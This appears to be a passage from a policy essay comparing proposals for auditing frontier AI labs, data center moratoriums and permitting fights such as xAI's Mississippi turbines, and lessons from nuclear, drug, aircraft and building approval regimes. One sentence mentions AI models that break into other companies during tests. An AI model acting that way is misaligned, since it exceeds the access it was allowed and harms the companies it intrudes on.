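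The audit proposals differ most in what happens after the audit:

| | Ball's proposal | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the lab | Private auditors that the government approves | Private auditors, which Commerce must license for the largest labs | Private auditors, with CAISI testing top models before release |
| Standard | The lab's own framework at first | The lab's framework, federal minimum requirements and, for the largest labs, adequate safeguards | Federal safety requirements and the lab's framework |
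| After a bad result | The lab loses its certificate | The lab responds and publishes; Commerce can suspend a model if danger is imminent | The lab publishes the government's findings and its response, and may still release |
| Protection from lawsuits | Perhaps for certified labs | For licensed auditors | No blanket protection |

All three would mostly avoid delaying releases, so supporters of the pro-building agenda could accept them more easily than Khanna's licenses. They would also do less about a model that seemed acceptable at release but turned out to be catastrophic. The House had not voted on the FRONTIER Act by mid-September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the floor.

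### Labs judged by their own rules

If an auditor only checks whether a lab kept its promises, a lab that promises little will pass easily. A careful lab with a detailed framework might fail because it missed one test, while a careless lab that never promised to run that test passes. Khan adds that such an audit would not establish whether the lab's public reports were complete or whether it had good reasons for what it withheld.

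Ball calls the criticism legitimate. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, and that the leading labs are best placed to write decent ones. He expects auditors to learn from working inside several labs and eventually agree on good practice. This is reasonable for the first few years, because officials who wrote detailed rules now might require something useless and then find it hard to remove, as with the second staircase. But auditors will not produce common standards automatically, and Ball has not decided whether they or a government agency should write the final ones.

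The House sponsors try to shorten that wait. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and require it to review them every year. Auditors of the largest labs would then assess whether the safeguards were adequate. The bill defines adequate as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Chilson, who wants safety reviews to account for the benefits they delay, should welcome that definition.

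An auditor would have trouble applying it, though, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a disaster. Applicants for an auditor's license would have to propose their own methods and benchmarks for Commerce to approve, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same lab. The bill would stop labs from being the sole judges of their own safeguards, but it would not set a common standard for judging them.

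### Labs that pay their auditors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, sees the same problem in auditing frontier AI labs. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and with only about five frontier labs, losing one client could mean losing a fifth of the market. Aviation regulators allow an even closer relationship by letting manufacturers' own employees carry out some inspections.

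Stout also doubts that private auditors would replace much of the government's role. The auditors would need licenses, access to company secrets and a way to withdraw certificates, all of which depend on state power. He would prefer rules on particular kinds of misuse, and perhaps identity checks for customers who want to use the most sensitive abilities. That would give developers more freedom but do little about models that break into other companies during tests, because no customer is involved.

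Under the FRONTIER Act, neither a lab nor its yearly auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the lab could not make payment depend on the audit's result. Licensed auditors would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. Commerce could order another assessment to check an auditor's findings, and could revoke the auditor's license if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. Despite these protections, Germer (2026) thinks the bill lacks truly independent verification, and argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late unless labs keep records as events happen.

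The bill also weakens a usual check on auditors, the fear of a lawsuit. A licensed auditor would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would agree to audit a company whose product might kill thousands of people. But the auditor would depend on the lab for its income, and if it were careless, it would risk only its license and reputation.

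Even an honest auditor may miss something that a lab hides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. Today's best audits reach the first, and the paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. An early certificate would therefore mean that an expert had reviewed the lab's evidence and found it convincing, which is useful but much less than proof of safety.

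The paper's 48 authors include Ball, Ramakrishnan, an employee of Fathom, and Lauren Wagner of the Abundance Institute, where Chilson and Smith work. They did not necessarily endorse every claim, and they were not speaking for their employers, but Wagner's participation suggests that some people who oppose government permission for new models can support outside audits of the companies. The paper recommends waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors, standard contracts to stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to audit the auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the labs.

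Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself. Private auditors are useful when an agency has too many cases to handle, but there would be only five labs to assess, and officials would not need to win the labs' business. Ball's objections about pay, computing power and speed apply here, and a president could also put more pressure on government employees than on a private firm.

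As a compromise, the government could collect a fee from each lab and use it to hire the lab's auditor. Private experts would still do the audits and labs would still pay for them, but a lab could no longer replace an auditor that gave it a bad report.

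## The case for restricting both data centers and AI models

Licenses, audits and certificates would leave AI companies free to build as many data centers as they can power. Some environmental groups and critics of the technology industry think this is the larger mistake. They want to keep the hearings, permits and lawsuits that slow construction, and many also want strict rules for AI models, so a deal that trades faster building for safer models doesn't appeal to them.

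### Building first and regulating later

*The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, an essay in the left-leaning New Republic, disputes the abundance agenda's main premise, Klein and Thompson's claim that the country has made building too hard. Companies are putting up data centers quickly, often against neighbors' wishes. Public meetings, air quality standards and lawsuits, which abundance supporters often treat as bottlenecks, are now the main ways residents fight back. On this view, weakening them would help the builders who need it least. The essay also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that data centers are driving up the price of land, which can make housing scarcer.

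The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objects to the growth of AI itself. It argues that the choice to pursue ever larger models left a few companies in control of the market, and that the public is now subsidizing firms that are becoming too big to fail. It calls the abundance agenda "a very convenient tool for big AI to justify expanding its energy needs".

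If AI Now is right, a government can't allow unrestricted building now and license models later, because by then the companies will be too important to refuse. Anthropic was already huge when it was forced to withdraw its two best models in June 2026, which counts somewhat against this argument. But both models were back within 19 days, and officials may find it harder to refuse a company once more of the economy depends on it.

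Environmental opponents made a similar case against the 2026 permitting act. Johnson (2026), in *Permitting the AI Bubble*, finds that the bill met all three main demands in a coalition's letter asking Congress for faster permits. Johnson calls the signers front groups for the data center industry. They included that industry's trade association and several fossil fuel groups, but also the American Council on Renewable Energy, which has its own reasons to want power lines. The bill's opponents included a coalition of 185 groups and the climate writer Bill McKibben, who said it would be "highly ironic" if Congress responded to an election about data centers by making them easier to build.

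Evidence is mixed on whether procedure is an obstacle. In the opinion article *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms*, Dorsey and Wagoner (2026) cite a Bloomberg report that half of planned data centers had been canceled or delayed at the start of 2026. They partly blame local moratoriums and slow grid connections. Johnson also describes Oracle trucking in liquefied gas for its data centers, and preparing to do the same for a huge project in New Mexico because state permitting problems had delayed the pipeline.

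Companies can build data centers quickly but often have to wait for power. Many build their own power plants instead, and more than three-fourths of the on-site power now coming online at data centers comes from natural gas, according to The New Republic. Faster permits for power lines might reduce the pollution that residents complain about, if the lines carried cleaner electricity and the companies then turned off their gas turbines.

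### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first Colossus data center in South Memphis in 2024. It ran the site partly on gas turbines without air permits, saying the turbines were temporary and did not need permits. The New Republic reports that more than a dozen local officials signed nondisclosure agreements and that some city council members knew nothing about the company's operations. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

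For its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It alleges that xAI and a subsidiary began installing turbines without permits in August 2025 and had at least 27 by April, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

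The NAACP estimates that the turbines could release roughly 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides each year. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says they could also release up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, and that the nearest homes are half a mile away. By the autumn, the alleged nitrogen oxide total had risen to more than 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. These are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the plant could emit, and nobody has established in court what it did emit.

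xAI answers that it did what the state told it. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator advised the company that the turbines needed no permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The company also argued that the Constitution does not allow citizen groups to bring such lawsuits.

Judge Debra Brown rejected both arguments on October 30, 2026. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, but ruled that the court did not have to follow that position. She also ruled that the plant was not a "mobile source" exempt from permits. The case can go ahead, though the court has not decided what xAI owes.

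The federal government had tried to end the lawsuit. In June the Justice Department argued that shutting off the turbines would harm national security, because they power xAI's Grok model, which the Pentagon says it depends on (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*). Brown let the department join the case but ruled on October 19 that the department could not dismiss it. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP itself, seeking a declaration that it could end the suit (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). This is good evidence for AI Now's worry, because government lawyers were treating a data center's power supply as too important to interrupt less than a year after the first turbines arrived.

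Southaven is weaker evidence against permitting reform in general. The NAACP is suing to enforce pollution limits, whereas NEPA only requires agencies to study a project's effects. Someone could support fast permits for power plants and still insist that every plant have one. The missing permit also didn't stop xAI from building. Fifteen months after the first turbines arrived, the NAACP had won the right to continue its lawsuit.

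The case shows why residents want to be able to sue. When the state regulator sides with the company and the federal government wants to protect it, a lawsuit may be the only option residents have left. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls such suits an "essential backstop". The 2026 permitting act lets people challenge a NEPA review only if they commented on it first. If a similar rule applied to air pollution suits, a company could avoid them by never applying for a permit, since residents would have nothing to comment on.

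Fines may not be enough to prevent this. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting from August 1, 2025 to the October ruling could cost xAI about $57 million. A court could count several violations, but a company might accept even a few hundred million dollars in fines to open a multibillion-dollar data center a year early. Johnson reports that Virginia proposed a $2.5 million fine after a Microsoft data center there ran its diesel generators for 24 hours and covered the neighborhood in smoke.

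### Stopping construction to control AI

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York presented a bill in March 2026 to stop data centers for a different reason. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, describes the moratorium as a pause on AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, and large data centers are hard to hide, so a government that lacks the experts to judge a model can still see whether a company is building a data center. A halt would also cost AI companies so much that they might accept rules they would otherwise fight.

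The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop new construction and upgrades to existing sites, so companies could not put better chips in old buildings. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it doesn't define, and any site above 20 megawatts with very dense server racks or liquid cooling.

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that:

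- require federal approval of AI products before release
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public
- keep new data centers from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or harming the environment
- let affected communities reject a data center
- deny data centers government subsidies and require union jobs

The first condition would require a license to release any AI product, not just frontier models. Sanders is therefore using a ban on building as leverage to obtain licensing. But a company that agreed to licensing would still face the other conditions. Almost any large building does some harm to the environment, and no law can guarantee that a technology will displace nobody. Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time without meeting the conditions, so they amount to a list of what its supporters would demand for their votes.

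Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, and it was still in committee in August. Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the bill, has also called for a national moratorium. At a press conference on November 17, Representative Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor, and other current and incoming members urged passage of the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). President Trump, who has pushed for more data centers, could still veto it.

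### What would end the other pauses

Most other moratoriums have little to do with the danger of AI models. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide pause on large data centers. She acted by executive order, although the legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium (Hughes 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). For a year, the state will not issue environmental permits to data centers above 50 megawatts that don't already have them. During that year, it is supposed to study their environmental effects and set rules on how they supply their own power (The Real Deal 2026, *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction*).

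In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause on data centers in September, while running for reelection. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it "a scam" that he would probably lift right after the vote. Abbott lost and lifted the pause in November (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised a moratorium of her own. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia has proposed a pause in his state, with exceptions for projects that meet certain conditions (Newsweek, 2026, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*).

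| Moratorium | Status in early December 2026 | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, national | Bills in committee | Laws on AI approval, jobs, wealth, electricity bills, the environment and local consent |
| Hawley, national | Proposed | A law guaranteeing that data centers won't raise rates |
| New York | In force since July | One year passes; the state plans to write standards by then |
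| Texas, Abbott | Lifted in November | Abbott's decision |
| Texas, Hinojosa | Promised for 2027 | The legislature meets to pass protections |
| Georgia, Warnock | Proposed | Exempts projects that don't raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals |

Only the national bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez addresses the models themselves. Companies could meet most of the other demands by paying for their own electricity and keeping the air clean, and could then train whatever models they liked. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, distinguishes between a coalition that demands accountability and one prepared to halt construction nationally. People who fear dangerous models may lose many of their allies once electricity bills stop rising.

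### Josh Hawley's two demands

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, voted against the permitting act and wants more control over both data centers and AI models. In November he became the first Republican senator to call for a national data center moratorium (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). A spokesperson said the moratorium should last until Congress passes a "bill of rights" guaranteeing taxpayers no rate increases.

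Hawley deals with models in a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he introduced with Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. It would create a Department of Energy testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that released such a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Testing would be compulsory, but the bill falls short of licensing because models would not have to pass. But the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and its options would include nationalization if superintelligence seemed likely.

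Keeping the two demands apart would let Congress settle the dispute over electricity prices without first agreeing on AI safety, an advantage over Sanders's approach. But the bills could still work against each other's aims. Another Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the GRID Act, would require data centers to have their own power source so that households don't pay for it. xAI did roughly that in Southaven. Unless regulators also enforced air permits, the GRID Act could protect customers from higher electricity prices while exposing some of them to pollution from a nearby gas plant.

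### Whether blocking sites blocks dangerous models

A pause in one state mostly sends projects to another. In July, Dorsey and Wagoner warned that moratoriums would drive data centers to places with more predictable rules, such as Texas. Two months later Texas announced its own pause, which suggests that pauses can spread to other states as well as push projects there. By then, according to counts Dorsey and Wagoner cite, legislators in 12 states had introduced moratorium bills and at least 54 local moratoriums had passed. Projects may not have to move far. xAI's turbines at a plant in Mississippi, for example, power a data center in Tennessee.

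A national moratorium would stop companies from moving between states but give them a reason to build abroad. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, so the ban would cut off allies as well as rivals. It would slow construction abroad as long as other countries depended on American chips, but it would also give those countries a strong reason to find alternatives.

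Existing data centers are a bigger problem for the argument. A training run at the 10^26 threshold takes about 70 million hours of H100 chip time. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the 495 megawatts at Southaven could power about 350,000 chips and finish the run in a little over eight days. If all construction stopped tomorrow, the leading companies would still have enough computing power to train many more models above the threshold.

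Those models would also keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given ability continued to halve every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the same chips could do eight times as much after two years. Researchers find some of these savings through experiments that need computing power themselves, so a freeze might slow this progress. AI Now points out that China's DeepSeek matched leading American models at a far smaller scale. That supports its claim that companies don't need so many data centers, but it also means that companies could still develop capable models if data center construction stopped.

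A moratorium on data centers would still slow frontier AI, because companies could no longer add computing power and could only use what they had more efficiently. They would have to choose between training new models and serving customers, and they might cut service to ordinary users before cutting their most ambitious training runs. A hospital using an old model would compete for chips with a lab trying to build superintelligence, whereas licensing could stop the lab without affecting the hospital.

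### Safety conditions on federal land

President Biden tried to use construction as leverage in a gentler way. His executive order of January 14, 2025 told the defense and energy departments to each find at least three federal sites to lease to companies for AI data centers. The government would speed up permits. In return, companies would pay the full cost, bring enough clean power for the site, meet security standards and evaluate the national security risks of the models they developed there.

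By April 2025 the Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites. On July 23 Trump signed an executive order that revoked Biden's and sped up data center permits. The new order still offered federal land but dropped the requirement to evaluate models. No company had built a data center under Biden's conditions, so nobody knows whether the bargain would have worked.

The policy would have had limited reach in any case. A company that disliked the conditions could build on private land, or lease a federal site and train its riskiest models elsewhere. Companies have reason to accept such conditions only if the government offers something that private land lacks, such as a grid connection two years sooner. Congress could have attached similar conditions to the faster permits and power lines in the 2026 act, where they would have applied to far more projects and survived a change of president.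 Instead, the conditions it set for data centers concern electricity and who pays for it.

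## What approval regimes did to nuclear power, medicines, aircraft and tall buildings

Both sides of the argument over licensing AI point to agencies that already approve dangerous products. Mark and Scher cite the American regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as models, while Chilson treats the drug regulator as a warning. Economists and engineers have measured some of these agencies' effects. Since 2023, England has run a new approval regime for tall residential buildings, which quickly went wrong and has partly recovered.

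All of these regimes require approval in advance, but they differ in what triggers a review, who decides, how long they may take, what happens if the decision is late, and whether officials are held accountable for harm caused by delay.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

An American company that wants to run a commercial reactor needs permission from the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the older procedure, which nearly every operating plant went through, the company first obtained a construction permit and later a separate license to operate. The decision on the operating license came after the company had spent most of the money. New York's Shoreham plant cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial service, largely because local and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning.

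In 1989 the NRC added a combined license that covers construction and operation, so a company can settle most disputes before it starts building. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia received theirs in 2012. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. Most of that delay came after the license, so slow approval can't have been the main cause.

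Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied the costs of 107 American plants. Each time the country doubled its nuclear capacity, the cost of a plant more than doubled. Repeating a design didn't lower costs. For three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

They then split the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* counts regulatory reviews among these costs and links their rise partly to design changes that the NRC ordered during construction. But indirect costs also include plenty of ordinary management, so the 72% is not the share due to regulation. An official account from 1988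 blamed the growing number of safety rules, along with the owners' reactions to them, rework, inflexible quality checks and low morale.

To measure the effect of regulation more directly, Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled the cost of the plant's containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attribute about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on site. Another 30% or so came from research and redesign, often done partly for safety. Most of the rest came from declining productivity that no rule directly required. According to one set of interviews, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because tools or materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded, or crews got in each other's way.

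The 30% is an uncertain guide to whole reactors, because the containment building's direct costs are only 3% to 4% of a plant's total and sorting the causes into categories takes judgment. Comparisons between countries also point to several causes. In *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West*, McMahon reports that another MIT team found costs of $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, and more than $8,000 in the West. The team attributed the gap more to design and construction management than to regulation.

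A thesis by Heikkilä finds evidence that both safety rules and local prices affect what reactors cost. European rules led the designers of a Korean reactor to add a second containment and a "core catcher" for molten fuel. These additions explain a significant part of a cost difference between Korean designs. But the French-designed reactor at Hinkley Point in England costs far more than its sister plant at Taishan in China largely because labor and materials are more expensive in England.

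Regulation made American reactors more expensive, though probably not by enough to explain most of the increase. Some of the added cost came from the timing of the rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC demanded more documentation and closer inspection of reactors already under construction, and the rate at which workers installed steel and concrete dropped sharply within a year. Companies can plan for a strict rule much more easily if they know about it before they start building.

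### New deadlines for the nuclear regulator

The NRC's reviews were themselves slow. The agency finished its safety evaluation of NuScale's small reactor design in 2020, after about three and a half years. It charges applicants by the hour, so they bear the extra cost of a slow review.

Congress tried to speed up reactor licensing with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The act cut the hourly fees the NRC charges for advanced reactors and made it easier for the agency to hire specialists. It also ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that safety regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The act set a target of 25 months for a final decision on applications to build an approved design next to an existing plant.

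In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order that gave the NRC 18 months to decide on any new reactor. It also capped the fees the agency could charge for a review, so the agency would have to pay to finish any review that ran late. The order directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026.

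The fee cap is a sensible fix for the hourly billing, but other pressure on the agency is harder to defend. In June 2025 Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, and the remaining commissioners may now hesitate to reject reactors as well as to delay them. No commercial reactor has yet gone from application to operation under the new deadlines, so nobody knows how the deadlines will affect cost or safety.

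### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Until 1962 an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

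Congress responded in 1962 by requiring the FDA's explicit approval for new drugs. Companies had to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the 1962 drug amendments. Companies had introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed nearly all of the fall to them. He found little evidence that the law had kept ineffective drugs away from patients. He estimated that patients lost about as much as they would have from a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

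Other economists soon disputed this, beginning with McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked, so the American law can't explain the whole fall. The FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962 and judged more than 1,000 ineffective, so some of the drugs missing from Peltzman's count probably wouldn't have worked either.

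His study is still a serious warning for anyone designing a license. Much of the burden came from the trials that companies now had to run before they applied, and faster reviews wouldn't shorten those trials. A law that limited the review of an AI model to 30 days could still cause long delays if it required evidence that took a year to collect.

### Industry fees in return for deadlines

By the late 1980s AIDS patients were protesting outside the FDA's headquarters. The agency's critics mostly complained that it took too long to approve drugs it eventually accepted. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA would commit to deadlines.

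The FDA charged companies $100,000 for a drug application with clinical data in 1993, and $573,500 by 2004. According to Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, the fees came to cover close to half the cost of drug reviews. In return, the FDA aimed to review 90% of the most important new drugs within six months. Its target for other drugs was 12 months, shortened to ten after 1997.

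The FDA can meet the deadline without approving the drug, by sending a letter that lists everything wrong with the application. If it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market. No law requires the FDA to meet the deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and if the FDA kept missing its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that it spends on staff.

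The average drug review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News, but the law doesn't account for the whole drop. Philipson and colleagues studied 662 approvals between 1979 and 2002 and found that review times were already falling by about 2% a year before the law. The law cut them by another 6% to 7% a year in its first five years, and by another 3% to 4% a year in the next five.

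They put the total gain to patients and companies at $18 billion to $31 billion, which they convert into 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at about 56,000 years of life, even assuming that the law was to blame for every drug that companies or the FDA later withdrew and that those drugs had helped nobody.

The apparent win for speed depends on an estimate of harm drawn from reports that doctors, patients and companies send in voluntarily, and they don't report most side effects. For the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, the estimate from those reports was about 1,350 deaths. Researchers who followed patients in California estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious cases of heart disease nationwide, 44% of them fatal. At about 16 years of life lost per death, the low end of that range comes to some 627,000 years, twice the highest estimate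 of the years gained from faster reviews.

An FDA official dismissed the California estimate as a mathematical model built on assumptions. A slower review also might well not have stopped Vioxx. The clearest evidence of the danger came from a trial that ended after approval, though critics say Merck, the drug's maker, knew of the problem earlier. But if a single mistake can cancel the benefit of a decade of faster decisions, a good average record is weak evidence of whether a regime is worth having. The same problem would arise with AI models, because most of the feared harm would come from one or two of them.

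### Approvals just before the deadline

Deadlines can also make decisions worse. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. After the 1992 law, approvals of important drugs clustered just before the six-month deadline, which had not happened before. A drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth.

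Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs after approval. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later getting a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind, and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. The researchers suspect that officials facing a deadline skimp on the final work of writing labels and planning how to manage risks.

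FDA staff Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute this in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the study contains data errors and does not account for obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected for both, the link was no longer statistically significant. The withdrawal figure looks especially fragile because only 2% to 3% of approved drugs leave the market for safety reasons, which would be about seven to ten drugs in a group of 337.

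Two other studies are more favorable to the deadlines. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found no significant difference in the rate of these warnings between drugs approved before and after 1992. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that little of the easily counted information in a drug's application predicts later safety problems. If so, giving reviewers a few more months with the same applications might not have helped.

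However, Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, worked on all three of the papers that defend the agency, so the FDA has partly been evaluating itself. There is strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions, but the evidence that they made drugs more dangerous is disputed. A legislator could reasonably keep the deadline but let officials extend it once for a stated reason. The FDA already gets three more months when a company submits major new information late in a review.

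### Aircraft makers that inspect their own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in three steps. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory's ability to keep building that design correctly, and each finished plane needs an airworthiness certificate. A new design or a major change to an old one triggers the review.

The FAA has no deadline for its decision, but a manufacturer's application for a large airliner expires after five years. A company that takes longer may have to meet whatever safety rules the FAA has adopted in the meantime.

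The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so Congress allows it to appoint private individuals to act on its behalf. Most of those who work on new airliners are the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing has run a unit of them since 2009. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, supervised by about 45 FAA staff. The arrangement is quick and uses inspectors who understand the aircraft, but Boeing pays the people who decide whether it has followed the rules.

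From February 2009 until January 2025, American passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person. Aircraft certification deserves only part of the credit, because airlines also improved their training and investigators publish the causes of serious accidents so that the whole industry can fix them. The record also leaves out the worst failure of American certification in this period, the Boeing 737 MAX, because its two fatal crashes were on foreign airlines.

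### The 737 MAX

In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing therefore did not have to recertify the parts of the design that had not changed. It also wanted to promise airlines that their 737 pilots would not need simulator training, so it had good reason to present the MAX as similar to earlier 737s.

The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. During development, engineers made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not know how powerful it had become. By then the agency had delegated most of the certification work, including the safety assessment of MCAS, to Boeing's unit. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

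The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA took 20 months to let it fly again.

Congress had been pushing the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law passed in October 2018, weeks before the first crash. It partly reversed course in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, managers may not interfere with those employees' work, and manufacturers must disclose important details of systems that can control the plane.

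Delegation was only part of the problem. An FAA engineer would also have struggled to judge a change that Boeing had not fully explained. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had failed to refit the bolts that held it, and even a fully independent review of the design would not have caught that. The private auditors that Ball proposes for AI labs would work for a separate company, but they too would depend on the lab to tell them what had changed.

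### England's queue for tall buildings

Before 2023, the developer of an apartment tower in England could choose a public or private building inspector. After the Grenfell Tower fire, Parliament took that choice away for residential buildings at least 18 meters or seven storeys high. The new Building Safety Regulator now has to approve the detailed design before construction starts ("gateway 2") and the finished building before anyone moves in ("gateway 3").

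The Building Safety Regulator is supposed to decide on a new building within 12 weeks. In August 2025 the median approval took 43 weeks, and only 39% of decisions were approvals, according to Housing Today (2026). If the regulator is late, a developer can ask a government minister to decide, but construction can't begin in the meantime. The regulator's *Building control approval application data, October 2025* (2025) shows that 152 applications for new buildings, containing 33,670 homes, were waiting for a decision by October 2025.

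Too few staff and too many applications were only part of the problem. English building rules mostly specify what a building must achieve, such as resisting the spread of fire, and leave the method to the designer. Mowshowitz, who had seen an approval rate of 30%, argued that a rate that low should be impossible, because applying is expensive and nobody would do it without a decent chance of approval. He concluded that developers must have had no way to learn what the regulator wanted except by applying.

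The regulator then improved quickly. In August 2025 it moved applications for new buildings to an "innovation unit", which replaced a system of separately assembled expert teams. Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator triples rate of Gateway 2 decisions* reported that the regulator was still behind on its plan to clear 91 old applications by the end of January 2026. But only three were left by late February (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). The regulator also began sending batches of applications to private engineering firms while keeping oversight (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data May 2026*, 2026).

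In the 12 weeks to November 1, 2026, the Building Safety Regulator approved 40 of the 42 new buildings and conversions it ruled on, with a median approval time of 20 weeks. It approved 92% across all types of work, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026).

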